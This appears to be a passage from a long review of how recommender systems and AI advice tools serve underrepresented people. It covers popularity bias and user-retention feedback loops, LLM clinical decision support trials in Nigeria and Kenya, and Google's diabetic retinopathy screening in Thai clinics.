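Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs, books or jobs, learn mainly from what their own users do. A listener who gives up on a music service therefore stops supplying the data that might have improved its suggestions. The experiments in earlier sections could not show this effect of bad advice because their participants had little reason to leave early.

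The underrepresented users in this section are people with unusual tastes, who can come from any background. However, *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites studies that found unequal service by language, gender and age as well as by preference.

### How popular items crowd out the rest

Many recommenders count which items the same people choose. Shani, Rokach and colleagues, in *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*, describe a simple version. The score for suggesting item $j$ to someone who chose item $i$ is

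$$\Pr(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{count}(i,j)}{\text{count}(i)}$$

where $\text{count}(i,j)$ is the number of people who chose both items and $\text{count}(i)$ the number who chose $i$. Suppose 50 people on a music service have played an obscure folk album. Twenty of them have also played the year's biggest hit, and five have played a second obscure folk album. The hit scores 40% and the second folk album 10%, so the service suggests the hit. But if 40% of all users have played the hit, its score reveals nothing about folk listeners. The second album is the better clue to their taste, but its score depends on five people, and a sixth would raise it by two points.

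Recommender systems show popularity bias when they suggest popular items more often than a user's own taste justifies. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) sorted people in a film dataset into blockbuster-focused, diverse and niche-focused viewers, and found that many algorithms gave even viewers who liked obscure films lists made up almost entirely of popular ones. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers run, and found that no group's recommendations matched its taste for popular films well. Niche-focused viewers fared worst and got none of the less popular films they liked.

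Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis with Last.fm listeners. The algorithms again favoured popular artists, but Abdollahpouri and Burke's measure, which compares the average popularity of what a group chose with that of what it was offered, gave different results from the film study. The result for accuracy was clearer: it was significantly worst for listeners with the least mainstream tastes.

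Newer work mostly confirms this. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) found that film and anime recommendations shifted most towards popular items for users with little interest in them. This was not true of music, perhaps because people play the same music repeatedly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that readers of little-known books often chose books on popular themes. Recommendations also matched these readers' preferences poorly, and the mismatch was largest for readers who liked both unusual themes and little-known books.

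These studies ran research algorithms on stored data, and commercial services may do better. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) tested Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music with simulated users and found no evidence that any group of listeners got music more popular than their own. YouTube Music's suggestions for listeners with unusual tastes came closest to an exception. Average popularity on Spotify's scale rose from 52.8 in the starting music to 58.0 in the suggestions, but this may be due to chance (p = 0.09). The test measured popularity, not accuracy, and the Last.fm results show that a group can get the least accurate suggestions without having the worst popularity bias.

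### Two meanings of calibration

Recommender researchers also call a list of suggestions "calibrated" if it matches the mix of a user's interests, which is different from agreement between confidence and accuracy. Steck (2018) used the word this way in *Calibrated Recommendations*. In his example, quoted in a 2025 survey of the same title, someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get about 70% romance and 30% action.

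A system optimized only for accuracy will not produce that list. Suppose this viewer wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film the other 30%, and the system recommends ten films. If all ten are romances, an average of seven will match what the viewer wants. If seven are romances and three are action films, the average falls to 5.8 (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3). The most accurate list therefore contains no action films. Steck showed that recommenders let a user's main interests crowd out lesser ones, and proposed reordering the finished list to restore the balance.

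The two meanings are independent. If the system assigns 70% confidence to each of the ten romances, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the list leaves out almost a third of what the viewer watches. The mixed list would match the viewer's interests, but the system would be badly overconfident if it assigned 95% confidence to every film on it.

Steck's remedy protects a person's minor interests but does less for someone whose main interest is rare. A system could meet a target for "folk" with the most popular folk songs, and a listener to one regional style might like none of them. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* proposes also matching how popular each user likes their music or films to be. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) had already found that groups more affected by popularity bias also got lists that matched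 their interests less well.

### How a badly served group shrinks

What happens if badly served users leave and the developer retrains the system on data from those who remain? Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, answered with a model. The size of each group in the next period is its present size times its retention rate, plus new arrivals:

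$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the number of users in group $k$ in period $t$, $R_k$ is the group's average error, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. The retention rate $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay, and it falls as the error rises.

Suppose 900 people with mainstream tastes and 100 with minority tastes join a service each month. Each month 90% of the mainstream users stay, but only 50% of the minority users do.

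| Month | Mainstream users | Minority users | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1,710 | 150 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 2,439 | 175 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 4,217 | 197 | 4.5% |
| 12 | 6,458 | 200 | 3.0% |
| 24 | 8,282 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Settled | 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% |

Suppose 900 people with mainstream tastes and 100 with minority tastes join a service each month, while 10% of mainstream users and 50% of minority users leave. Each group grows until as many people leave each month as join. Its size is then monthly arrivals divided by the share who leave, a formula Ma (2024) also uses in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*. The service settles at 900/0.1 = 9,000 mainstream users and 100/0.5 = 200 minority users. People with minority tastes make up 10% of those who try the service but 2.2% of its users and, if everyone is equally active, 2.2%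 of its data. The developer would see no decline, because total numbers grow throughout and the minority group never gets smaller. The minority share falls because mainstream users stay for ten months on average and minority users stay for two.

The example keeps retention fixed, but in the full model retention depends on the data. As the minority's share falls, retraining gives less weight to its tastes, so the error for minority users rises and more of them leave.

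Even two groups that start at equal size can become unequal in this way. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a service must choose a single number for all its users, half of whom want 1 and half −1. Each user's error is the squared distance from what they want. The best choice is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. With a retention rate of $e^{-\text{error}}$, 37% of each group stays. If chance moves the number to 0.1, 44% of the first group stays but only 30% of the second. Once the groups reach the sizes that these rates imply, the best number is 0.12, which favours the first group further. Eventually the service gives the first group exactly what it wants.

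Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, worked out when a minority can avoid this fate. In their model, a recommender guesses which of two kinds of content each visitor prefers. Right guesses make that visitor's group return more often, and wrong ones less often. The niche group eventually stops coming if the majority's share of users is above a threshold. When both groups visit equally often, the threshold simplifies to

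$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

where $s$ measures how far the average profiles of the two groups overlap, relative to the strength of the niche group's own profile. With an overlap of 0.5 the niche group is lost once the majority exceeds 67% of users, and with an overlap of 0.1 it survives until the majority reaches 91%. The overlap depends partly on the training data, so the threshold itself moves as the groups change. Still, the formula suggests that being rare is less dangerous for a group if the system can recognise its members. A folk listener who also plays the hits may be harder to serve than one who plays only folk.

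### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues also proposed a training method to stop the decline. Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which a group with 2.2% of the data contributes very little. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest average error that could result from reweighting the data within set limits. The developer chooses the limits by estimating how small the smallest group might be. In practice, training minimises

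$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,(\ell - \eta)_+^2\,\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\eta$ is a threshold, and the plus sign means that errors below the threshold count as zero. With a threshold of 0.5, errors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.16. Training therefore concentrates on the worst errors, whoever suffers them. It needs no group labels, unlike the training that made abstention fair in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This suits recommenders, because services rarely know in advance which tastes they serve badly.

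In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training served both groups well at first, but in most runs accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. Accuracy for the minority was 75% even when it supplied only 1% of the data.

The researchers then tested the method on autocomplete, software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, of which between 10% and 90% were probably in African American English and the rest in standard American English. In each of 1,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, a worker retyped ten tweets in one of the two varieties using the system's suggestions. Among those who retyped African American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who said they would use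 the suggestions for their own writing from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard American English.

If those answers predicted real behaviour, the benefit would grow over time. With 100 arrivals a month, a group with 70% monthly retention settles at 333 users and a group with 85% at 667. But the researchers simulated the later user numbers because a live experiment would have cost too much. They also assigned workers to type tweets in African American English instead of recruiting people who speak it. The test shows that better predictions please people who have to type this variety, but people who speak it might react more strongly to bad predictions, as Black participants did to the voice assistant's errors.

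The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, although the training target did not distinguish between the two. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) explains that common fairness rules, such as giving two groups equal rates of correct decisions, can leave a group shrinking if they equalise something other than what makes its members stay. A developer therefore has to find out what users care about before choosing what to equalise.

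Another weakness of robust training is that it identifies badly served groups only by their high error, so it can treat noisy or malicious data as a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the people it protects may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

### What users do with a wrong prediction

In the exit model, users respond to bad predictions only by leaving. Real users may also adjust their stated opinions towards the prediction. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested this on MovieLens, which shows a predicted rating for each film. They randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest unchanged. Users' own ratings tended to move towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

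People's opinions of films are unsettled enough for predicted ratings to influence them. According to Sami's 2009 lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations*, participants who rated a film again gave it the same rating about 60% of the time, and were more consistent when they saw an accurate prediction. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later studied this influence in three laboratory experiments, including how predictions affect people's preferences at the time they consume something.

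Predictions that influence ratings make it harder to measure how well a system serves unusual tastes. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars but sees a prediction of four and enters four. The system then records a perfect prediction instead of a one-star error. Wrong predictions are most common for people with minority tastes, so their records would hide the most error. Retraining on those ratings makes the mistake harder to remove, and Sami notes that manipulation can partly sustain itself for this reason.

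Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. A user may therefore come to distrust a recommender while still entering ratings that make it look accurate, and the developer might not learn of the problem until the user leaves.

Recommenders could warn users with minority tastes about weak guesses by showing how confident they are in each recommendation. They usually fill a list of fixed length, so weak guesses appear alongside strong ones and look the same. Shani and colleagues describe a 2003 test by McNee and colleagues, which marked uncertain recommendations on MovieLens with one or two dice. Most users noticed the dice, and after a little training most understood them. They avoided films with dice when the task called for a safe choice and looked for them when it called for a risky one. The dice did not change users' overall attitude to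 MovieLens, although trained users thought its recommendations were more accurate with the dice.

However, in the test, a film counted as risky when few people had rated it. A viewer who loves obscure films would see dice beside most of what she might enjoy, including films the system had good evidence she would like. A more useful warning would depend on how much data the system has about the viewer as well as the film.

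Shani and colleagues asked 160 volunteers, mostly students at an Israeli university, whether suggested tags suited a photograph and whether suggested films were related to another film. Some suggestions came with a confidence display, either a bar chart, a fuel gauge or a range of stars, which always showed higher confidence for relevant suggestions than for irrelevant ones. Participants identified good suggestions no better with these displays, and they took longer with the photographs. They still liked the displays and trusted them when relevance was hard to judge.

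Participants were more likely to believe the display when they were unsure about a relevant suggestion, and tended to ignore it when they were unsure about an irrelevant one. If the same holds for underrepresented users, they would be influenced more by high scores than by low ones, although people whose scores are too high need warnings more than encouragement. The film test also used only the 200 most popular films, so that participants would recognise them, and it can't show how people use confidence figures for films they have never heard of.

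A recommender could also abstain by leaving out weak suggestions. Shani and colleagues point out that users may mistake a short or empty list for a malfunction and trust the system less. People with rare tastes would get the shortest lists.

### How much of the loop researchers have observed

The best field evidence on which users leave a platform comes from Shashidhar and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon Music. They analysed about 410 million interactions on a large commercial music platform and found that listeners who preferred niche music left at a disproportionately high rate. Users whose preferences the system matched less well were also more likely to leave.

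This pattern fits the exit model, but it does not prove that bad suggestions drove people away. Listeners with unusual tastes might leave because the catalogue lacks their music, or because they are more willing to try other services. Ma, who works at Yelp, accounts for such hidden differences by modelling the chance that a user leaves as $(1-q)(1-e)$, where $q$ is the quality of the recommendations and $e$ stands for everything else that keeps a person on the service. Even with equally good recommendations ($q$ = 0.75), a user with $e$ = 0.25 has a 19% chance of leaving in each period, three times the 6% chance for a user with $e$ = 0.75.

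Experiments can separate the two causes, and one suggests that recommendations do affect retention. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports live tests on a commercial video platform. The researchers changed the ranking to account for signs that users were putting up with videos they did not want, and more people returned the next day. But a test of users as a whole can't show whether those with minority tastes benefit. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test of retention-focused recommendations on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, but it also did not report separate results for minority groups.

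Short tests can also be misleading about who stays. In one of Ma's simulations, a new algorithm raised recommendation quality by 75% for badly served users and lowered it by 6% for well-served ones. Losses among long-staying users took time to build up, so the number of users rose for two periods, stayed above its old level until the seventh and then settled below it. A one-period trial would have made the change look like a success.

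No published study appears to have shown the full feedback loop on a real service, in which poor suggestions cause badly served users to leave, their departure reduces the training data, and the retrained system then serves the remaining members of their group worse. The evidence for the last two steps comes from simulations. Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their model to real listening data and found that the pattern of departures was consistent with it, but they did not observe successive retraining.

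Leaving is also an imperfect sign of lost trust. The exit model assumes that people decide from their current error rate, without memory, whereas players in the betting game stayed cautious long after the errors had stopped. Shashidhar and colleagues assume that users leave only after a sustained drop in quality. Some users may distrust a service's suggestions but stay for its catalogue and find music by searching. This may partly explain why *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found more very active users with niche tastes than expected in three standard datasets. Those datasets can't show how many similar users had already left.

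A company that judges itself only by its number of users has little reason to cater to those with minority tastes. In the worked example, raising minority retention from 50% to 90% would eventually add 800 users, but if the same change lowered mainstream retention from 90% to 89%, the service would lose 818. However, the 2025 study found that data from very active niche users improved recommendations for both mainstream users and others with niche tastes. There was no trade-off between overall performance and popularity bias when these users got the most weight in training. A service that drives them away may therefore be giving everyone else worse recommendations.

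## Language-model advice for health workers in Nigeria and Kenya

A health worker decides whether to trust a language model's advice, but the patient bears the consequences and usually never sees what the model wrote. The underrepresented people in this section are mostly patients, while researchers measured the trust of the workers treating them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), note that most training data come from high-income health systems. Models may therefore be poorly suited to the diseases, record-keeping and shortages of poorer countries.

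### A second opinion in two Kano clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 660 patients and 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. These workers train for three years, mainly in prevention, basic treatment and maternal care. In understaffed public clinics they may be the main providers, although a nurse or physician is supposed to supervise them.

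Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The worker sent the notes and plan to a language model, read its feedback and wrote a revised plan. The patient then saw a physician, who started afresh and provided all the treatment, so the model's advice could not harm anyone. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

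The model's instructions listed the tests the clinic could do and its rules for treating common diseases. They called for two or three short, direct sentences, but not for any statement of how sure the model was. The researchers told the workers that the feedback might be flawed and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. The safety of such a tool in real use would depend on how well workers can judge its advice.

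Workers changed the tests for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescriptions for 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the advice had helped them provide better care. At the end, 17 of 19 workers said they trusted the model's advice, and 18 felt more confident in their own decisions. Ten of 18 also agreed that the advice contained errors, yet workers had reported an error after only 0.5% of visits. They had to explain each error in writing, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

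The physicians saw much less benefit. The record system initially always showed them the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings made after they fixed this error. The table covers about 450 patients.

| Physicians' judgement | Before the advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan not fully appropriate | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Missing diagnosis | 43% | none |
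| Missing medication | 38% | −2.5 points |
| Wrong or unnecessary medication | 21% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

For 51% of patients, physicians judged the two plans equally harmful or harmless. For the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. The share of plans that could do severe harm fell by about one percentage point, which may be due to chance. If the benefit is real, it is concentrated in a few dangerous cases.

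### What the laboratory tests showed

Physicians can be wrong too, so the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. The table compares these results with the tests in each plan. Patients without symptoms count as not having the condition.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
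| Of these, tested in the worker's first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested in the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested in the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests for patients without the condition, first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The advice removed 22 malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but it added 36 tests for patients without the other two conditions, and workers found only one more case of each. The lost malaria case was the worker's mistake. The model had advised starting treatment only after a positive malaria test, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

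The physicians' plans would have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, and more malaria cases than the workers' plans would have. Agreement with a physician is therefore an imperfect measure of good care. The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they also show little benefit from the advice. The share of treatments that didn't match the test results hardly changed from about 7%. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so it can't show how the advice would work during an outbreak.

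### The worker as a filter

The common defense of imperfect AI advice, that a human makes the final decision, holds only if the human follows good advice more often than bad. To test whether health workers did, Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to classify each recommended change by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it, and to judge whether the worker had followed it.

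The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient, and workers followed 34% of them. The last two columns show how often workers followed each kind of recommendation, calculated from the published averages.

| Subject of the recommendation | Changes per patient | Towards the physician's plan | Away from it | Followed, if towards | Followed, if away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.97 | 50% | 44% | 52% | 35% |
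| Tests | 0.92 | 40% | 53% | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.64 | 57% | 25% | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 1.16 | 63% | 19% | 24% | 23% |
| All | 3.76 | 53% | 35% | 37% | 34% |

The rest had no clear direction, such as replacing one drug that the physician had not prescribed with another. For prescriptions and tests together, the model made 0.86 recommendations per patient towards the physician's plan and 0.92 away from it.

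Overall, workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing recommendations that moved their plan towards the physician's. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% did so, compared with 53% if they had picked at random. They filtered recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients to some degree, perhaps because they knew more about these, but hardly filtered those about tests, which were the model's worst.

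Poor notes explain some of the bad advice. The researchers replaced the worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the worker's plan and asked the model for feedback again. Test recommendations pointing towards the physician's choice rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those pointing away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Prescription advice did not improve significantly. With the physician's observations, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

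### Why reviewers who read only the notes were kinder

Three academic doctors at a university and teaching hospital in Kano also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two doctors assigned to each patient. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic doctors didn't know which plan was which. They had the physician's notes and all test results but had not met the patients.

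They found errors in 63% of the first plans, and the advice reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians, rating plans for the same 59 patients, found errors in 93% of the first plans and an insignificant drop of 4 points after the advice. The two groups of doctors agreed on whether a plan would cause short-term harm hardly more often than expected by chance.

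Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors valued the model's frequent prompts to treat it more than the on-site physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have had a better sense of long-term risk, but the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have judged that they had come about something else or would not keep taking the tablets. The clinic had also instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. Yet in the sample reply that Abaluck and colleagues reproduce, which concerns a patient with a painful leg joint, the first recommendation is to recheck the patient's blood pressure and start or adjust treatment if it stays high.

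Another reason is that reviewers and the model both work from the written record. A plan that addresses every abnormal figure in the notes looks thorough, and reviewers can't see what the worker failed to ask or write down. Abaluck and colleagues make this criticism of note-based reviews in general, but they can't tell from their data how much the problem contributed here.

The physicians tended to rate the plan they believed to be AI-assisted more favourably, so prejudice against AI does not explain their harsher verdict. They correctly guessed which plan followed the model's advice 58% of the time.

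### Better notes but similar outcomes in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a similar tool in actual patient care. Clinical officers, who train for three years, provide most of the treatment at its clinics. The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. From early 2025, it checked the record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The officer had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it.

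Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits at Penda, which had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who read a sample of the notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

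When language models rather than physicians rated the notes, the estimated reduction in treatment errors rose to between 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. This fits the pattern in Kano, where the reviewers who relied most on the text viewed the advice most favorably.

The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the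 tool.

Among the 9,347 patients analyzed, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13). The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

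The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a small improvement. Its estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than in an ordinary public clinic.

The panel did rate notes higher when officers had the tool. Across 2,000 visits, these officers had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The trial's senior author, Bilal Mateen, calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

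Patient satisfaction would be a poor warning sign of inappropriate treatment. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients seem to have judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed the advice attached to 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 pieces as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 cases.

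The panel rated the advice neutral or worse in at most 82 of the other 716 cases. So in at least 634 cases, the panel considered the advice safe but disapproved of how the clinician used it, presumably because the clinician had not followed it fully enough. The Kenyan clinicians' main failing was therefore neglecting good advice, whereas the Kano workers followed helpful and unhelpful advice at similar rates. But the Kenyan panel judged the advice from records, and on-site physicians might have rated it more harshly.

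In an earlier audit at Penda, clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the recommendations in 67 of those visits (58%). The clinician's first notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the tool's advice led to a full or partial correction in 118 of those (22%).

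This contrast probably overstates how readily clinicians accept bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" such advice without changing anything, but has to change a decision to follow a correction. Such advice can do harm by repeating the clinician's mistake and making it look confirmed, though the reviewers found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

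Penda increased clinicians' reliance on the tool. At the start of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both in the AI group and in the group whose clinicians could not see the alerts. Managers then coached the AI group and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

Whether such coaching helps patients depends on the quality of the alerts. The colours rate the clinician's plan, not the tool's confidence. For diagnosis, they tracked errors, which reviewers found in 46% of visits that ended on red, 35% on yellow and 21% on green. For tests, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colours did not track errors, although few visits ended on red for tests. Tests were also the weakest part of the advice in Kano, where coaching workers to follow every test recommendation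 would have moved their plans further from the physicians'.

### When equally accurate advice helps some patients less

A model can be equally accurate for every group and still help some patients less, because clinicians also have gaps in their experience. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries, about half of whom lived in the United States.

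The doctors diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs, naming up to three possibilities for each. They then saw a suggestion from an image classifier and could make it their main diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. The analysis covered 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who completed at least ten images. Without help, dermatologists included the correct disease among their guesses 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians did so 19% of the time. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI on the Fitzpatrick scale) than on lighter skin.

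The classifier was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of the doctors' first choice from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. But the suggestions helped primary-care physicians less with dark skin, widening their accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists.

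Researchers suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. A suggested diagnosis helps only if the doctor can recognise that it fits. Before seeing any suggestions, primary-care physicians who treated mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Clinicians with little experience of a group may therefore be worse at judging advice about that group, even if the advice is as good as it is for other groups.

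When the doctors' first choice was correct, they replaced it with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all three of their own guesses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their first choice 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14%. Unlike the Kano workers, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis after every image. Some doctors received suggestions from an artificially improved version of the classifier that was right 84% of the time. They weren't told its accuracy, but they accepted its suggestions somewhat more often than doctors using the other version did, even on images where both versions suggested the same disease. Their trust depended on the classifier's past accuracy, as the students' trust in their chatbot did when they got feedback on it.

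The gap widened despite feedback, perhaps because ten images are too few to learn what a disease looks like on different skin. A photograph also gives a doctor far less information than an in-person examination.

### Why trust stayed high

The Kano workers' trust did not depend on whether the advice improved their plans. They could not easily have known whether it did, because an unnecessary anaemia test looks like careful medicine and the procedure did not include telling them what the physician had found. They may also have given polite answers because their employer's research partners ran the survey.

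Some Kenyan clinicians said they trusted the tool less when it recommended a drug that their pharmacy did not stock or a test that their clinic could not do, errors they could spot at once. The 2024 audit found other signs of poor local fit. The tool flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although oxygen levels are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also interpreted "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

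Visible mistakes like these were rare, and the reviewers thought 99% of the advice matched local guidelines. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians' confidence grew over the first eight months, while use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. However, they often skipped the tool when a case seemed familiar. A clinician who wrongly believed a case was routine would not have asked for advice, which is one reason Penda made the later version run automatically.

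Nobody has shown how much of the bad advice comes from training on data from rich countries. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model in a rich and a poor country, or with a model trained on local records. The Kano instructions already described local conditions, and Korom and colleagues found that adding Kenyan guidelines and clinic rules to the instructions helped without retraining. Penda's clinicians still asked for the tool's advice to include more locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines. Incomplete notes and the difficulty of judging a patient from text could produce bad advice in any country. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), for instance, tested 46 physicians on skin cases without telling them that some of the model's answers were wrong, and found false reliance alongside better overall accuracy.

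The experiment also kept the Kano workers from referring patients to a physician, which they said they would have done for 77% of the patients outside the study. A chatbot for Indian health workers builds this kind of deferral into its design. Almost all of the Kano workers said the model made them more confident in their own decisions. If that confidence led them to refer fewer patients, the advice could do harm even when every recommendation was sound.

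## Eye screening in Thai clinics by a system that rejects poor images

Google designed its eye-screening software to give no result when a photograph fell below a set standard of quality, whereas the language model in Kano advised on every patient, even when the notes were sparse. When nurses in Thai clinics began using Google's software, it rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, and patients had to travel to a specialist instead.

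The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. The software recognised signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

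The Thai patients were underrepresented both by country and by the quality of their images. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a paper on AI in poorer settings, reports that the developers worked with high-quality scans of patients in the United States and India. Photographs from a busy Thai clinic were often of lower quality.

### Why the clinics' photographs failed

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers from Google and their Thai partners watched nurses screen patients at 11 clinics and interviewed them. A separate study measured the software's accuracy. According to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), the visits lasted eight months and the clinics were in two provinces, Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The clinics therefore can't represent the whole country.

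Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues report that nurses usually sent normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. If a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and typically heard back within days. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but did not know how to judge its severity.

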